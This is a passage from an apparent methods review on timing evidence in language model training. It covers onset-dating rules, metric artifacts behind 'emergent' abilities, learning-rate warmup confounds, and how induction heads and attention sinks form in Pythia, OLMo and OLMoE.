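The same suppressing head shows how much a date can depend on the measurement. If a structure counts as having appeared once its measurement reaches half of its final value, the head's attention to the repeated name gives an onset between steps 2,000 and 3,000. The amount by which the head's output lowers that name's score gives an onset between steps 3,000 and 5,000. At step 3,000, the head was already attending to the repeated name, but its output had only about a fifth of its final effect.

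Each common rule has its own weakness:

| Rule for the onset | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| First checkpoint above a fixed threshold | A noisy curve can cross the threshold early, and the researcher has to pick the threshold |
| Half of the final value | It requires the finished run, and misleads if the score later falls |
| Steepest rise | The answer depends on the axis and on any smoothing |
| First statistically reliable effect | A larger test set detects the same effect earlier |
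| Change of state in a statistical model | The answer depends on the measurements that go into the model |

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) dated convergence to the first step at which test accuracy crossed a threshold slightly below its maximum. To divide training into phases, they fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a run moves through a small number of hidden states and infers the state at each checkpoint. Its input was 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size, from 40 training runs per task. They chose the number of states with a statistical criterion, so they did not have to judge by eye where one phase ended.

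This removes some of the freedom to choose a convenient date, but Hu and colleagues still had to choose the 14 statistics. They also rescaled each statistic using its mean and spread across up to 1,000 checkpoints, so the label for an early checkpoint can depend on later ones. The method suits finished runs but would need changes to give warnings during training.

Whether the axis is linear or logarithmic affects how sudden an event looks and when it seems to happen. In a large model from the 2022 study, the rise from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens takes up about 1% of a linear axis and looks almost vertical. On a logarithmic axis, it spans one of the 12 doublings between steps 32 and 131,072. In a small model trained on 10 billion tokens in total, the same rise would take up a quarter of a linear axis.

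The steepest point moves because the slope on a logarithmic axis equals the slope on a linear axis multiplied by the number of tokens so far, which gives more weight to later changes. Suppose a score's rate of improvement follows a bell curve peaking at 3 billion tokens, with a standard deviation of 1 billion. The steepest rise comes at 3 billion tokens on a linear axis and at 3.3 billion on a logarithmic axis, which is about six checkpoints later on the small models' grid.

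These choices can easily create a match. Suppose the grid has 14 intervals and switching between reasonable rules can move each onset by one interval in either direction. A researcher who is free to switch can then match any two events up to two intervals apart, which raises the chance of matching an unrelated pair from 7% to 33%.

Olsson and colleagues chose their phase-change window from the slope of the in-context learning score, then highlighted the same window in their other plots. This makes the plots easy to compare, but a stricter test would use the induction heads' own scores to date when they form, by a rule fixed in advance, and then compare that date with the one from the in-context learning score.

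### Choosing checkpoints around a jump

Some methods take too much compute to run on every checkpoint, so researchers pick a few. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, a study of how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) picked checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and shifts in the activity of the middle layer. For Pythia-1B, they chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, plus the final one. Accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion.

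They then trained crosscoders, small networks that describe the internal activity of several checkpoints using one shared list of features. For each feature, they estimated how much it contributed to the right answer at each checkpoint. Early in training, many of the important features detected particular pieces of words, such as "-ans". By the end, more detected grammatical classes, such as prepositions.

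Selected checkpoints can show that the model relied on different features at different stages. They cannot date the change, since a feature first seen at 4 billion tokens could have formed at any point after the previous checkpoint at 1 billion. They are also poor evidence that a feature caused the jump, because the researchers chose checkpoints on either side of the jump, and any feature that formed between them will seem to coincide with it.

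The study contains a partial control. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion tokens and the end of training, yet Bayazit and colleagues found that many important features were specific to one of those two checkpoints. Features evidently change even when the ability does not, so new features that appear during a jump in ability may be unrelated to it. A fuller control would run the same analysis on equally spaced checkpoints from a period when accuracy is stable, and could use the 140 other Pythia checkpoints between those two. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of checkpoints can influence their conclusions.

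Accuracy on the whole test also averaged over skills that the model learned at different times. The model learned agreement with irregular plurals by about 1 billion tokens, but it didn't learn agreement across a distracting clause between subject and verb until about 4 billion. A researcher who used the average to date agreement could miss a structure that supports only one of these skills.

Researchers face a related problem when they define an event as the lowest or highest point on a curve. The lowest of many noisy measurements is likely to be too low by chance. To address this, Dahiya and Blondin found the low point with one set of names and measured it again with another set, whose low point fell at the same checkpoint. They also chose the copying heads using one set of sentences and tested them on another.

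### Are sudden abilities artifacts of the metric?

An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score it. The dispute began with comparisons between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo countered that many of the reported jumps came from the scoring. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument, a model's chance of being right may rise smoothly while a pass-or-fail score jumps.

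Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model earns credit with probability p^10:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When only whole answers are scored, steady progress on single tokens looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success. A researcher who dates the onset to when half of the whole answers are correct will place it when each token is already right 93% of the time. A structure that had been improving the answers all along would then seem to have formed much too early.

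Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they plotted the same results with continuous measures, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist. In one reply, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues compared models by training loss instead of size. They found that abilities appeared once the loss fell to a certain point, and that continuous measures did not remove this tipping point. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites another reply, in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. How well the models learned the biographies changed sharply with model size and with the proportion of biographies in the mix, even when measured by loss.

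*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation between the two positions. At some model sizes, runs with different random seeds split into two groups, one that performs well on a task and one that performs poorly. The proportion of successful runs changes smoothly with size, but a researcher who trains only one model at each size may see a sudden jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found the same pattern with continuous loss measures, so pass-or-fail scoring cannot fully explain it.

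Most of this evidence compares finished models, but a claim about timing needs evidence from within a training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly together as one small model trained. Two of them, word length and vocabulary, describe the model's output, so a single change in its writing could have moved both. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) is a broader test, covering five sizes of Pythia with ten seeds each. In these runs, some abilities appeared abruptly when the model learned the attention patterns the task requires, and the timing varied by chance.

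Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some sudden abilities but not all of them, and that it remains unclear which ones reflect a real change in the mechanism. The choice of metric does not explain the 2022 result on induction heads, because the in-context learning score and the induction-head scores are both continuous.

Even with continuous measures, a researcher who looks only for an attention head that changes sharply at the same time as the ability could overlook the heads responsible. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads learned induction gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp change in behaviour.

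A strict score can also hide an event. At the low point of the dip in Pythia-160M, neither of the two names was the model's most likely next token in 98.7% of sentences. If Dahiya and Blondin had counted only sentences where the right name ranked first, the score would have been close to zero and the dip would have been very hard to see.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a claimed jump in ability by using a continuous score where possible, separating easy examples from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from the prompt, and looking for internal measures that change before the ability does.

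### A procedure for dating onsets

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, show how to fix these choices in advance. They studied a small model that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". It was right 94% of the time by step 925, but had almost entirely stopped following this rule by step 3,500. Before reading the relevant data, they recorded every metric, threshold and prediction they would use to confirm a claim. They stored these in a version-control system, which dates every change, and reported the predictions that failed.

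One prediction was that the model's average preference for "she" over "he" would cross zero as accuracy collapsed. In the two runs where the measure met its preset requirements, the crossing and the collapse were 0 steps apart in one run and 100 in the other, with checkpoints every 100 steps. This match is limited evidence about the mechanism, because accuracy also depends on whether "she" or "he" is more likely, so the two measures should change together even though they used different prompts.

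Li and Sreedhar also made predictions about public Pythia models, which others had trained on different data. They correctly predicted that smaller models would lose more of the rule, but one prediction about exact sizes missed its threshold by 0.008. They had fixed the threshold beforehand, so they had to count the miss as a failure.

A study that uses timing to identify a mechanism can follow these steps:

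1. State the claim and the order of events that would refute it. If the claim is that a structure gave rise to an ability, it fails if the ability clearly comes first.
2. List the structures to be searched, and report how many there were, including those that did not match.
3. Choose one continuous measure and one onset rule for the structure and the ability, along with the axis and any smoothing. Pilot runs are useful for this, but they should not count as evidence.
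4. Choose the checkpoint grid. The gaps should be smaller than the shortest delay that matters to the claim.
5. Record these decisions with a date, then measure every checkpoint on the list.
6. Report each onset as an interval. If the structure appears between steps 2,000 and 2,050 and the ability between steps 2,300 and 2,350, the structure came first. If the intervals overlap, the order is unknown.
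7. Test the same prediction on a run that played no part in the earlier choices, and report the result whether or not it succeeds.

For induction heads, the formula fitted by Aoyama and colleagues predicts that formation starts at about step 780, or 0.4 billion tokens, when each step uses 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A researcher could predict an onset between steps 700 and 860, then train a new small model and save it every 25 steps from step 400 to step 1,600, which takes only 49 checkpoints. The researcher would also predict that induction heads start to form in the same interval between checkpoints as the gain from context starts to rise, or in an earlier one.

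Few studies have made predictions of this kind. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective. Researchers usually analyse the finished mechanism, design a measure of it, and apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. This can show that the measure rose before a known event, but it reveals little about how often the measure would rise without a subsequent event. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to fix the measure and a warning threshold, apply them to new runs during training, and count the false alarms and the events that came without warning.

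## Testing whether the training schedule caused the event

A structure and an ability can appear at the same point in training because the developers changed a training setting there, even if both onsets were dated by rules fixed in advance and on closely spaced checkpoints. The learning rate changes at every step of the warmup and again during decay. Many developers also change the batch size, the weight decay or the data partway through a run. Such a change affects the whole network at once, so it can bring on several structures and abilities together.

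### What warmup does to a network

Training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high, and a network with a single weight, x, shows why. Suppose its loss is ½λx², where λ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The slope at x is λx, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts η times the slope:

new x = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

A step moves x closer to the minimum at zero if ηλ is less than 2, but overshoots and leaves x farther away if ηλ is more than 2. With a curvature λ of 1,000, for example, training is stable only when the learning rate η is below 0.002.

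A real network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest curvature, called the sharpness, sets the limit on the learning rate. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, varied the warmup of several kinds of network, including transformers, and tracked the sharpness. When the rising learning rate passes the limit, the loss goes up for a while, the weights move to a flatter region, and the loss falls. The flatter region allows a higher learning rate, which they found to be by far the main benefit of warmup. Standard transformers start in flat regions and tend to move into sharper ones, so they can pass the limit repeatedly until the warmup ends. A longer warmup makes each episode smaller. Adam behaves similarly, but its limit depends on a version of the sharpness that accounts for how Adam rescales each weight's steps.

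A bump in the loss curve during warmup can therefore come from instability, with no new mechanism behind it.

Warmup also changes the pace of training. If the learning rate rises in a straight line to a peak η over W steps, the learning rates of the first t steps add up to:

ηt² / 2W

Under Adam, the size of a step depends much more on the learning rate than on the size of the gradient, so the sum of the learning rates up to a given step is a rough measure of how far the weights could have moved. In a linear warmup of 1,000 steps, half of the total comes in the last 293. An ability that improved steadily with the distance moved would seem to start slowly and then speed up until the warmup ended, which could look like the start of a phase change on a plot against steps.

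### Two ways a schedule can produce a coincidence

The schedule might cause the structure and the ability separately. For example, a higher learning rate might help a model form induction heads and, through a different mechanism, use context better. The claim that the heads cause the ability would then be false.

Alternatively, the schedule might cause the structure, which then causes the ability. In that case the claim is true, and the schedule only determines when the structure and the ability appear.

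Matching onsets are weaker evidence in both cases, because a researcher who sees them doesn't know which case applies. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the onsets would match if the claim were true than if it were false. If an unrelated structure is equally likely to form in any of 14 intervals between checkpoints, its onset matches the ability's 7% of the time. If the true mechanism always matches, it is 14 times as likely to match as the unrelated structure. But if the schedule causes half of all structures to form in the same interval as the ability, the mechanism is only twice as likely to match.

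Repeating the run with the same schedule doesn't improve this ratio, because the schedule would produce the same match each time. Changing the schedule is more informative. If the structure then forms much later but the ability appears at the original time, the structure did not cause the ability. If both move by the same amount, the structure may have caused the ability, or the schedule may have caused each separately. To distinguish these, a researcher has to keep the schedule the same and prevent the structure from forming. The ability should still appear if the schedule causes it separately, but not if it depends on the structure.

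### The schedule in the 2022 study

Olsson and colleagues state in their main text that the phase change does not appear to match any scheduled change. Their technical notes on the small models give a more complicated picture:

| Event in the small models | Tokens of training |
|---|---|
| Warmup | 0 to 1.5 billion |
| Phase change, according to the technical notes | About 1 to 3 billion |
| Phase change, according to the main text | About 2.5 to 5 billion |
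| Cut in weight decay, at step 4,750 | About 5 billion |

If the phase change runs from 1 to 3 billion tokens, its first quarter overlaps with the last third of the warmup. The notes list warmup as the only change of settings in that range. If the phase change runs from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the warmup is already over, but weight decay is cut right at the end of the window. Either way, the window includes a planned change, so the statement in the main text is too strong for these models.

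If the phase change began at about 1 billion tokens, the end of the warmup cannot have started it, because the warmup ended half a billion tokens later. If the learning rate rose linearly, it was at two-thirds of its peak when the phase change began. Reaching a certain learning rate could still have been the trigger.

The one-layer models are the best evidence against the idea that warmup caused the phase change. They had the same warmup as the other small models but no phase change, so warmup alone does not produce one in every transformer. It might still trigger something that only deeper models can do, such as using one layer's output in a later layer, which Olsson and colleagues suggested as the common cause. A two-layer model with smeared keys also went through the phase change earlier than an ordinary one with the same schedule, which suggests that the schedule does not determine the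 timing.

About halfway through training, every small model's loss curve deviates slightly at the step where the developers cut weight decay. This deviation is an artifact of the schedule and can be explained without reference to the models' depth or attention heads. One six-layer model also has an unexplained spike in its loss that the other models lack. All the models shared the same schedule, so the schedule alone cannot explain the spike.

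The phase change occurs at a similar point in all the deeper models, which shared a training schedule, so timing alone would not have distinguished it from an artifact of that schedule. The one-layer models provide more useful evidence because they show the effect of the weight-decay cut but not the phase change.

The increase in tokens per step in the two largest full-scale models is another planned change that may have fallen inside the main text's window. It is unlikely to have caused the phase change, because the four smaller full-scale models went through the phase change without such an increase.

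### Pythia's warmup

Pythia's warmup takes up 1% of training, so it ends at step 1,430, after 3.0 billion tokens. The learning rate then follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak at step 143,000. The checkpoints around the warmup are:

| Step | Tokens | Learning rate as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.5 billion | 18% |
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 36% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 70% |
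| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | Almost 100% |

Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so a structure that is missing at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000 could have formed before or after the warmup ended at step 1,430. The window that Olsson and colleagues reported, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, corresponds to about steps 1,190 to 2,380 in Pythia, so it includes the end of the warmup. The released Pythia-160M's accuracy at choosing between two names could also have reached its low point before or after the warmup ended. If the dense retraining kept Pythia's schedule, its low point came about 1,400 steps after the end of the warmup.

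The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts that induction heads start to form in Pythia at about step 390, when the learning rate is at 27% of its peak, so they would form at least partly during warmup. Comparing Pythia models of different sizes does little to test whether warmup is responsible, because they all have the same warmup length. The repeated runs in PolyPythias change the starting weights and the data, but not the schedule.

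The models do differ in their peak learning rates. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card lists a peak of 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.00012 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. If induction heads formed when the learning rate reached 0.0001, they would appear at step 143 in the smaller model and step 1,192 in the larger, an eightfold difference. Aoyama and colleagues' estimate of the effect of model size, including its margin of error, allows at most a 1.8-fold difference between these two models. This counts against the idea that induction heads form when the learning rate reaches a fixed value. The comparison is imperfect because larger models generally need lower learning rates, so the same rate may affect them more strongly.

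Researchers also need to know which version of Pythia an older study used. EleutherAI retrained the suite and replaced the original models in March 2023, partly because the models' learning rate schedules did not match. In the original suite, the learning rate fell to zero in the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, but only to a tenth of its peak in the smaller ones. At step 130,000, it was at about 2% of its peak in the two largest models and about 12% in the others. Someone who compared the original models late in training could have mistaken an effect of the lower learning rate for an effect of size. In the retrained suite, the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak in every model, and all models use the same batch size. EleutherAI found no difference in benchmark results between the two versions, but a change in when an internal structure forms would not necessarily affect those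 results.

### A change in representations that coincides with warmup

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found a change that lines up with warmup in both Pythia and OLMo 2. They recorded the list of numbers that the final layer produces at the last token of a text, for many texts, and measured how many independent directions these lists varied in. If a share p₁ of the variation lies along the first direction, p₂ along the second, and so on, the effective number of directions is:

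exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − ...)

The value is 2 if two directions each account for half of the variation, but only 1.06 if one of them accounts for 99%.

This number fell rapidly while the learning rate was rising, and early checkpoints produced repetitive text that depended little on context. It then grew two- to threefold as the models' predictions came to match how often short phrases appear in the training data. Finally, it shrank again while the models improved at questions that depend on longer stretches of text. The loss fell almost steadily throughout.

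The initial collapse is a good candidate for a schedule artifact, but the only evidence is that it coincides with the learning-rate warmup. Li and colleagues compared released models, all of which had a warmup, so they could not tell whether the collapse happens without one. They also showed in simple models that phases of this kind can arise from the training objective, the uneven frequencies of words and the limited size of a model's internal representations, which suggests a possible cause other than the schedule. The later expansion and contraction don't coincide with any abrupt change in the learning rate, which was falling smoothly by then.

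In Pythia, the predicted onset of induction heads falls in the same period as the collapse. Warmup could cause both, so the shared timing doesn't show that the collapse prepares the network for induction.

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out the warmup. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) studied how well recent changes in Pythia's weights predict the next ones. Their first measurement, at step 7,000, looks back over five checkpoints to step 2,000, the first checkpoint after the warmup. When their results coincide with events others have reported, they note the match but draw no conclusion about mechanism. Leaving out the warmup is sensible for a study of long-term trends, but a study of induction heads would lose the whole period in which they start to form.

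### Does the schedule affect whether induction heads form?

*Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule* (Qu and Liu, January 2026) tested this directly. Qu and Liu trained a two-layer transformer with 12 heads per layer, like one of the small models in the 2022 study, on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They tested for induction heads much as Olsson and colleagues had, using a random sequence of ten tokens repeated five times. They used the score of the best head, which would be about 0.1 by chance.

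They first kept the learning rate constant from the first step. To make the runs comparable, they trained each one until its learning rates added up to 3, which took 50,000 steps at the lowest rate and only 500 at the highest. They then repeated the experiment with a linear warmup of 100 steps:

| Learning rate | Constant from the start | After a 100-step warmup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | No induction heads | No induction heads |
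| 0.0006 | No induction heads | Induction heads |
| 0.006 | No induction heads | No induction heads |

The model with a warmup to a learning rate of 0.006 had no induction heads even when training was extended to 5,000 steps. Of several warmup lengths tested at the middle learning rate, 100 steps gave the fastest onset. Adding a cosine decay after the warmup made little difference, as induction heads still formed at 0.0006 but not at 0.006.

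The two runs at 0.0006 had almost the same amount of training, since a 100-step warmup lowers the sum of the learning rates by only 0.03, or 1% of the total. Their different results seem to depend on how the first steps go. A high rate at the very start may cause instability with lasting effects. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that Adam's running averages can retain the effects of such instability, and that this can damage performance. Qu and Liu did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with their results at the lowest rate, where the model formed no induction heads with or without a warmup.

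These results come from a short exploratory study of one small architecture. The study reports no repeated seeds, so a difference between two runs could partly be luck. The three learning rates are a factor of ten apart, so the limits of the successful range are unknown. The score measures only where the best head attends, not whether its output makes the right token more likely. A model that had no induction heads after 5,000 steps might have formed them later.

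A larger gap is that Qu and Liu did not report how much each model gained from context. If the models without induction heads had gained as much as the one with them, that would count against the 2022 hypothesis. If they had gained little, the result would fit the hypothesis, but a poor schedule could also have harmed induction heads and the use of context separately. The study suggests that the schedule can determine whether induction heads form at all, but it doesn't show what happens to the model's ability to use context.

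### When induction heads form under a fixed schedule

Aoyama and colleagues' experiments provide a different kind of evidence, because the timing of the event changed while the training schedule stayed the same. They trained each of their own models on 1 billion tokens, with a peak learning rate of 0.0005, a cosine decay, and a warmup over the first 1% of steps. The warmup therefore ended at 10 million tokens, whatever the batch size. They fitted three connected straight lines to the best head's score and took the first bend as the onset.

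The table below applies their formula to three of the batch sizes they used, with sequences of 1,024 tokens. The last column gives the sum of the learning rates up to the onset, assuming the cosine decay ends at zero.

| Sequences per step | End of warmup | Predicted onset in steps | Predicted onset in tokens | Summed learning rate at onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Step 2,441 | 4,670 | 19 million | 1.7 |
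| 64 | Step 153 | 1,680 | 110 million | 0.8 |
| 512 | Step 19 | 780 | 407 million | 0.3 |

Something other than the end of the warmup must determine when induction heads form in these models. If the end of the warmup triggered them, they would form at about 10 million tokens in every run, but their predicted onset is about 2 to 40 times later.

The onset isn't constant in steps, tokens or summed learning rate either. From the smallest batch size to the largest, the number of steps before the onset falls by a factor of six and the summed learning rate by a factor of five, while the number of tokens rises by a factor of 21. The model seems to learn more from each step when the step covers more text, but the gain is less than proportional. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with two more seeds and found that the onsets hardly moved. When they fitted the formula to four-fifths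 of the models, it also predicted the onsets in the remaining fifth well.

The formula has no term for the learning rate or the warmup because neither varied across the study's own models, so the omission isn't evidence that these settings don't matter. Those models' peak learning rate of 0.0005 is close to the 0.0006 at which Qu and Liu's model formed induction heads, so the two studies are compatible. The formula may also reflect some effect of warmup, through the six Pythia models among the 35 used to fit it. Pythia has by far the most tokens per step in the set and is the only family whose predicted onset falls well inside the warmup. If warmup delayed Pythia's induction heads, part of that delay would appear in the formula as an effect of batch size and text length.

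### Changes later in training

Induction heads form too early for decay to be a likely cause, but many other abilities appear later, when developers often change several settings together. The technical report on an Italian language model, *EngGPT2* by Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), describes a typical sequence:

| Stage | Tokens | Learning rate | Other planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
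| 1 | About 600 billion | Warmup, then gradual decay | Batch size doubles at step 19,076 |
| 2 | About 1.5 trillion | Constant at 0.0001 | New data mixture |
| 3 | About 400 billion | Linear decay to almost zero | New data mixture |

When the batch size doubles at step 19,076, each later step covers twice as much text. An ability that improves steadily with every token will then improve twice as fast per step, so a plot against steps will bend there. Plotting the same results against tokens removes this bend but not every effect of the larger batch, which also makes the gradient less noisy.

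The third stage is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. As the learning rate fell, the share of English educational web text dropped from 48% to 21%, and the combined share of three datasets of mathematics, code and general instruction rose from 13% to 41%. Ciarfaglia and colleagues also relaxed a setting that encourages even use of the model's specialised sub-networks. If the model's mathematics had improved sharply at the start of this stage, the new data and the lower learning rate would both be obvious explanations. OLMo 2 poses the same problem, because its short second stage also combines a falling learning rate with higher-quality text.

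To separate the two, a researcher can start four runs from the last checkpoint before the change:

| | Learning rate stays constant | Learning rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | Control | Effect of decay |
| **New data** | Effect of data | Combined effect |

If a structure forms only in the two runs with new data, the data is responsible. If it forms only in the run with both changes, neither change is enough alone. All four runs should start from the same saved optimizer state.

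Learning rate decay also complicates comparisons between a checkpoint from the middle of a run and a model that has finished training. At step 72,000, about halfway through training, Pythia's learning rate is still at 55% of its peak. If EleutherAI had planned a run of 72,000 steps, the rate would have fallen to 10% by the end. Both models would have trained on the same amount of text, but the finished one would normally have a lower loss. This is because a high learning rate keeps the weights jumping around a low point in the loss, while a lower rate lets them settle closer to it.

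An ability that is absent at step 72,000 might therefore be present in a finished run of that length. The checkpoints show when the ability appeared under Pythia's schedule, not how much text a model needs to learn it. The schedule can also distort the order of events. Suppose an attention head finds the right token by step 50,000, but noise in the other weights keeps the model's answers wrong until the learning rate falls. The ability will seem to appear long after the structure, even though the model needed no new mechanism.

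One way to avoid this is to take several checkpoints from the main run, train each a little longer while lowering the learning rate to the same final value, and measure both the structure and the ability at the end of each branch. This is easiest with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, because every branch starts from the same learning rate.

### How to test for a schedule artifact

The first step is to plot every planned change, including changes to batch size, weight decay, text length and data, on the same graph as the two onsets. The list of changes should come from the configuration files and training logs, since a paper's main text may omit some. An onset that coincides with a planned change is a reason to run further tests, but not proof of an artifact.

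The most direct test is to change the length of the warmup and keep the peak, batch size and data the same. Suppose a structure forms at step 390 under Pythia's warmup of 1,430 steps. Different explanations predict different onsets when the warmup is half or twice as long:

| What determines the onset | 715-step warmup | 1,430-step warmup | 2,860-step warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps or tokens | 390 | 390 | 390 |
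| Summed learning rate | 280 | 390 | 550 |
| Reaching 27% of the peak rate | 195 | 390 | 780 |

Checkpoints every 25 steps would be enough to tell these apart. The test also takes little compute for a small model. Fully training Pythia-160M took 1,030 GPU-hours, so its first 3,000 steps should take about 22. Testing three warmup lengths with three seeds each would take about 200 GPU-hours.

Step count and token count lead to the same prediction in this test, so separating them requires changing the batch size. If the batch size doubles, a structure that depends on the number of steps still forms at step 390, while one that depends on the number of tokens forms at step 195. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts an onset between the two, at about step 300.

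With these runs, the researcher can plot the structure and the ability against steps, tokens and summed learning rate. If the curves from different runs line up on one of these axes, that quantity probably governs the timing. Replotting a single run is much less informative, because the order of events within it is the same on all three axes. Summed learning rate is also only a rough guide. Qu and Liu's two runs at 0.0006 had almost equal totals, but only one formed induction heads.

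A researcher who suspects that the end of the warmup caused the event can restart Pythia from step 1,000 with its optimizer state, if the saved files pass the replay check. One branch continues the warmup as planned, and the other holds the learning rate at 70% of its peak. If the structure and the ability appear at the same time in both branches, they did not depend on the warmup finishing.

Finally, the researcher needs a control model that is trained on the same schedule but cannot form the structure. If the ability still appears on time, the structure is not necessary for it, and the schedule becomes a more plausible cause. If the ability does not appear, the schedule alone is not enough to produce it. This second result is convincing only if the control can still form nearly everything except the structure. A one-layer transformer does not meet this condition, because it lacks every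 mechanism that needs two layers.

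## Separating structures that change at the same time

A researcher who has ruled out the training schedule may still find that several structures formed in the same window as the ability. Suppose an attention head and a group of neurons both form between the same two checkpoints as the ability. The researcher would expect this timing whether the head or the neurons were the mechanism. It makes both more plausible than a structure that formed at another time, but gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

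### Learning to combine layers

Olsson and colleagues raised the best-known objection of this kind against their own hypothesis. They noted that the phase change may be the point at which a model learns to combine layers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position that later layers take as input. Once a model can use what an earlier layer has added, two-layer mechanisms other than induction heads could also help it use context.

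Some of the 2022 evidence fits this explanation well. Among the small models, the deeper networks first differ in loss from the one-layer network during the phase change, as they would if their extra layers only became useful then. Other heads also specialise around then. Barez and colleagues cite work by Aoyama and Wilcox in which heads that follow grammatical relations formed during the same period as induction heads.

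Even if this explanation is right, the 2022 hypothesis could still be true, because learning to combine layers might lead to induction heads, which then produce in-context learning. The hypothesis would be false only if much of the gain from context came from other mechanisms, and removing the induction heads is one way to test that. In small attention-only models, removing them eliminated almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change onwards, so little of it could have come from other mechanisms.

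The objection is stronger for ordinary transformers, which also have MLP layers. These layers process each token position separately, and in-context learning could come from interactions between them and attention heads. Olsson and colleagues have no results from removal experiments on the full-scale models.

### Induction heads and attention sinks in three models

An attention sink is a head that puts much of its attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers sometimes treat the formation of sinks and induction heads as a single development. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The abstract gives ten checkpoints per model, but the limitations section gives eight for OLMoE.

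Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct token was at least 50 times the baseline for other positions. For a sink, the attention to the first token had to be at least 30 times the baseline and stronger than any other pattern tested. The table gives the first tested checkpoint at which each model passed a milestone:

| Model | Three induction heads | 10% of heads are sinks | 50% of heads are sinks |
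|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 41 billion | 419 billion |

Xu concludes that sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE. That figure depends on the 50% milestone. With the 10% milestone, the measured gap in OLMoE is only twofold. However, OLMoE's induction heads were present at the first published checkpoint and may have formed much earlier.

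The OLMo result is firmer. OLMo had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but none of its heads counted as a sink at 52 billion. Induction heads can therefore form without sinks, at least in this model.

The share of sinks in OLMo then rose from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint Xu tested. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but the share could have risen steadily over the 147 billion tokens between the two checkpoints, which is about half of Pythia's entire training run.

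In Pythia, the two kinds of head appear together because Xu's main comparison included no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000. A separate check of measurement noise included step 1,000, where the strongest head already scored 125 times the baseline, so at least one induction head had formed by 2.1 billion tokens. Xu does not give the share of sinks at that step. Measuring it there and at step 2,000, which is also in the released suite, might show that induction heads came first in Pythia too.

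### The early heads are often not the final heads

Xu also compared the induction heads present when the first ones passed the threshold with those present at the end of training. The overlap is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. It was about a third in every model, but the reported overlaps and group sizes imply quite different histories:

| Model | Early heads | Kept | Dropped out | Joined later | Overlap |
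|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

OLMo kept its only early head and gained two more. In the other two models, strong heads lost the induction pattern. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times. The threshold doesn't explain the low overlap, which stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

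To find out whether the lost heads still mattered, Xu switched them off and measured accuracy on induction sequences made of random tokens. In Pythia, removing the three heads that later dropped out lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at formation but did not lower it at the end of training, by which time all three had turned into attention sinks.

In OLMoE, removing the three lost heads lowered accuracy by 10.3 points at formation and by 4.0 points at the end of training. By then, one of them had become a sink and no longer mattered. The two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its own earlier occurrence, and removing one of these alone lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. The full models got only about 4–5% of the sequences right at the end of training, so these drops are large relative to a small base. Xu also removed random heads from the same layers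 for comparison, which did much less damage.

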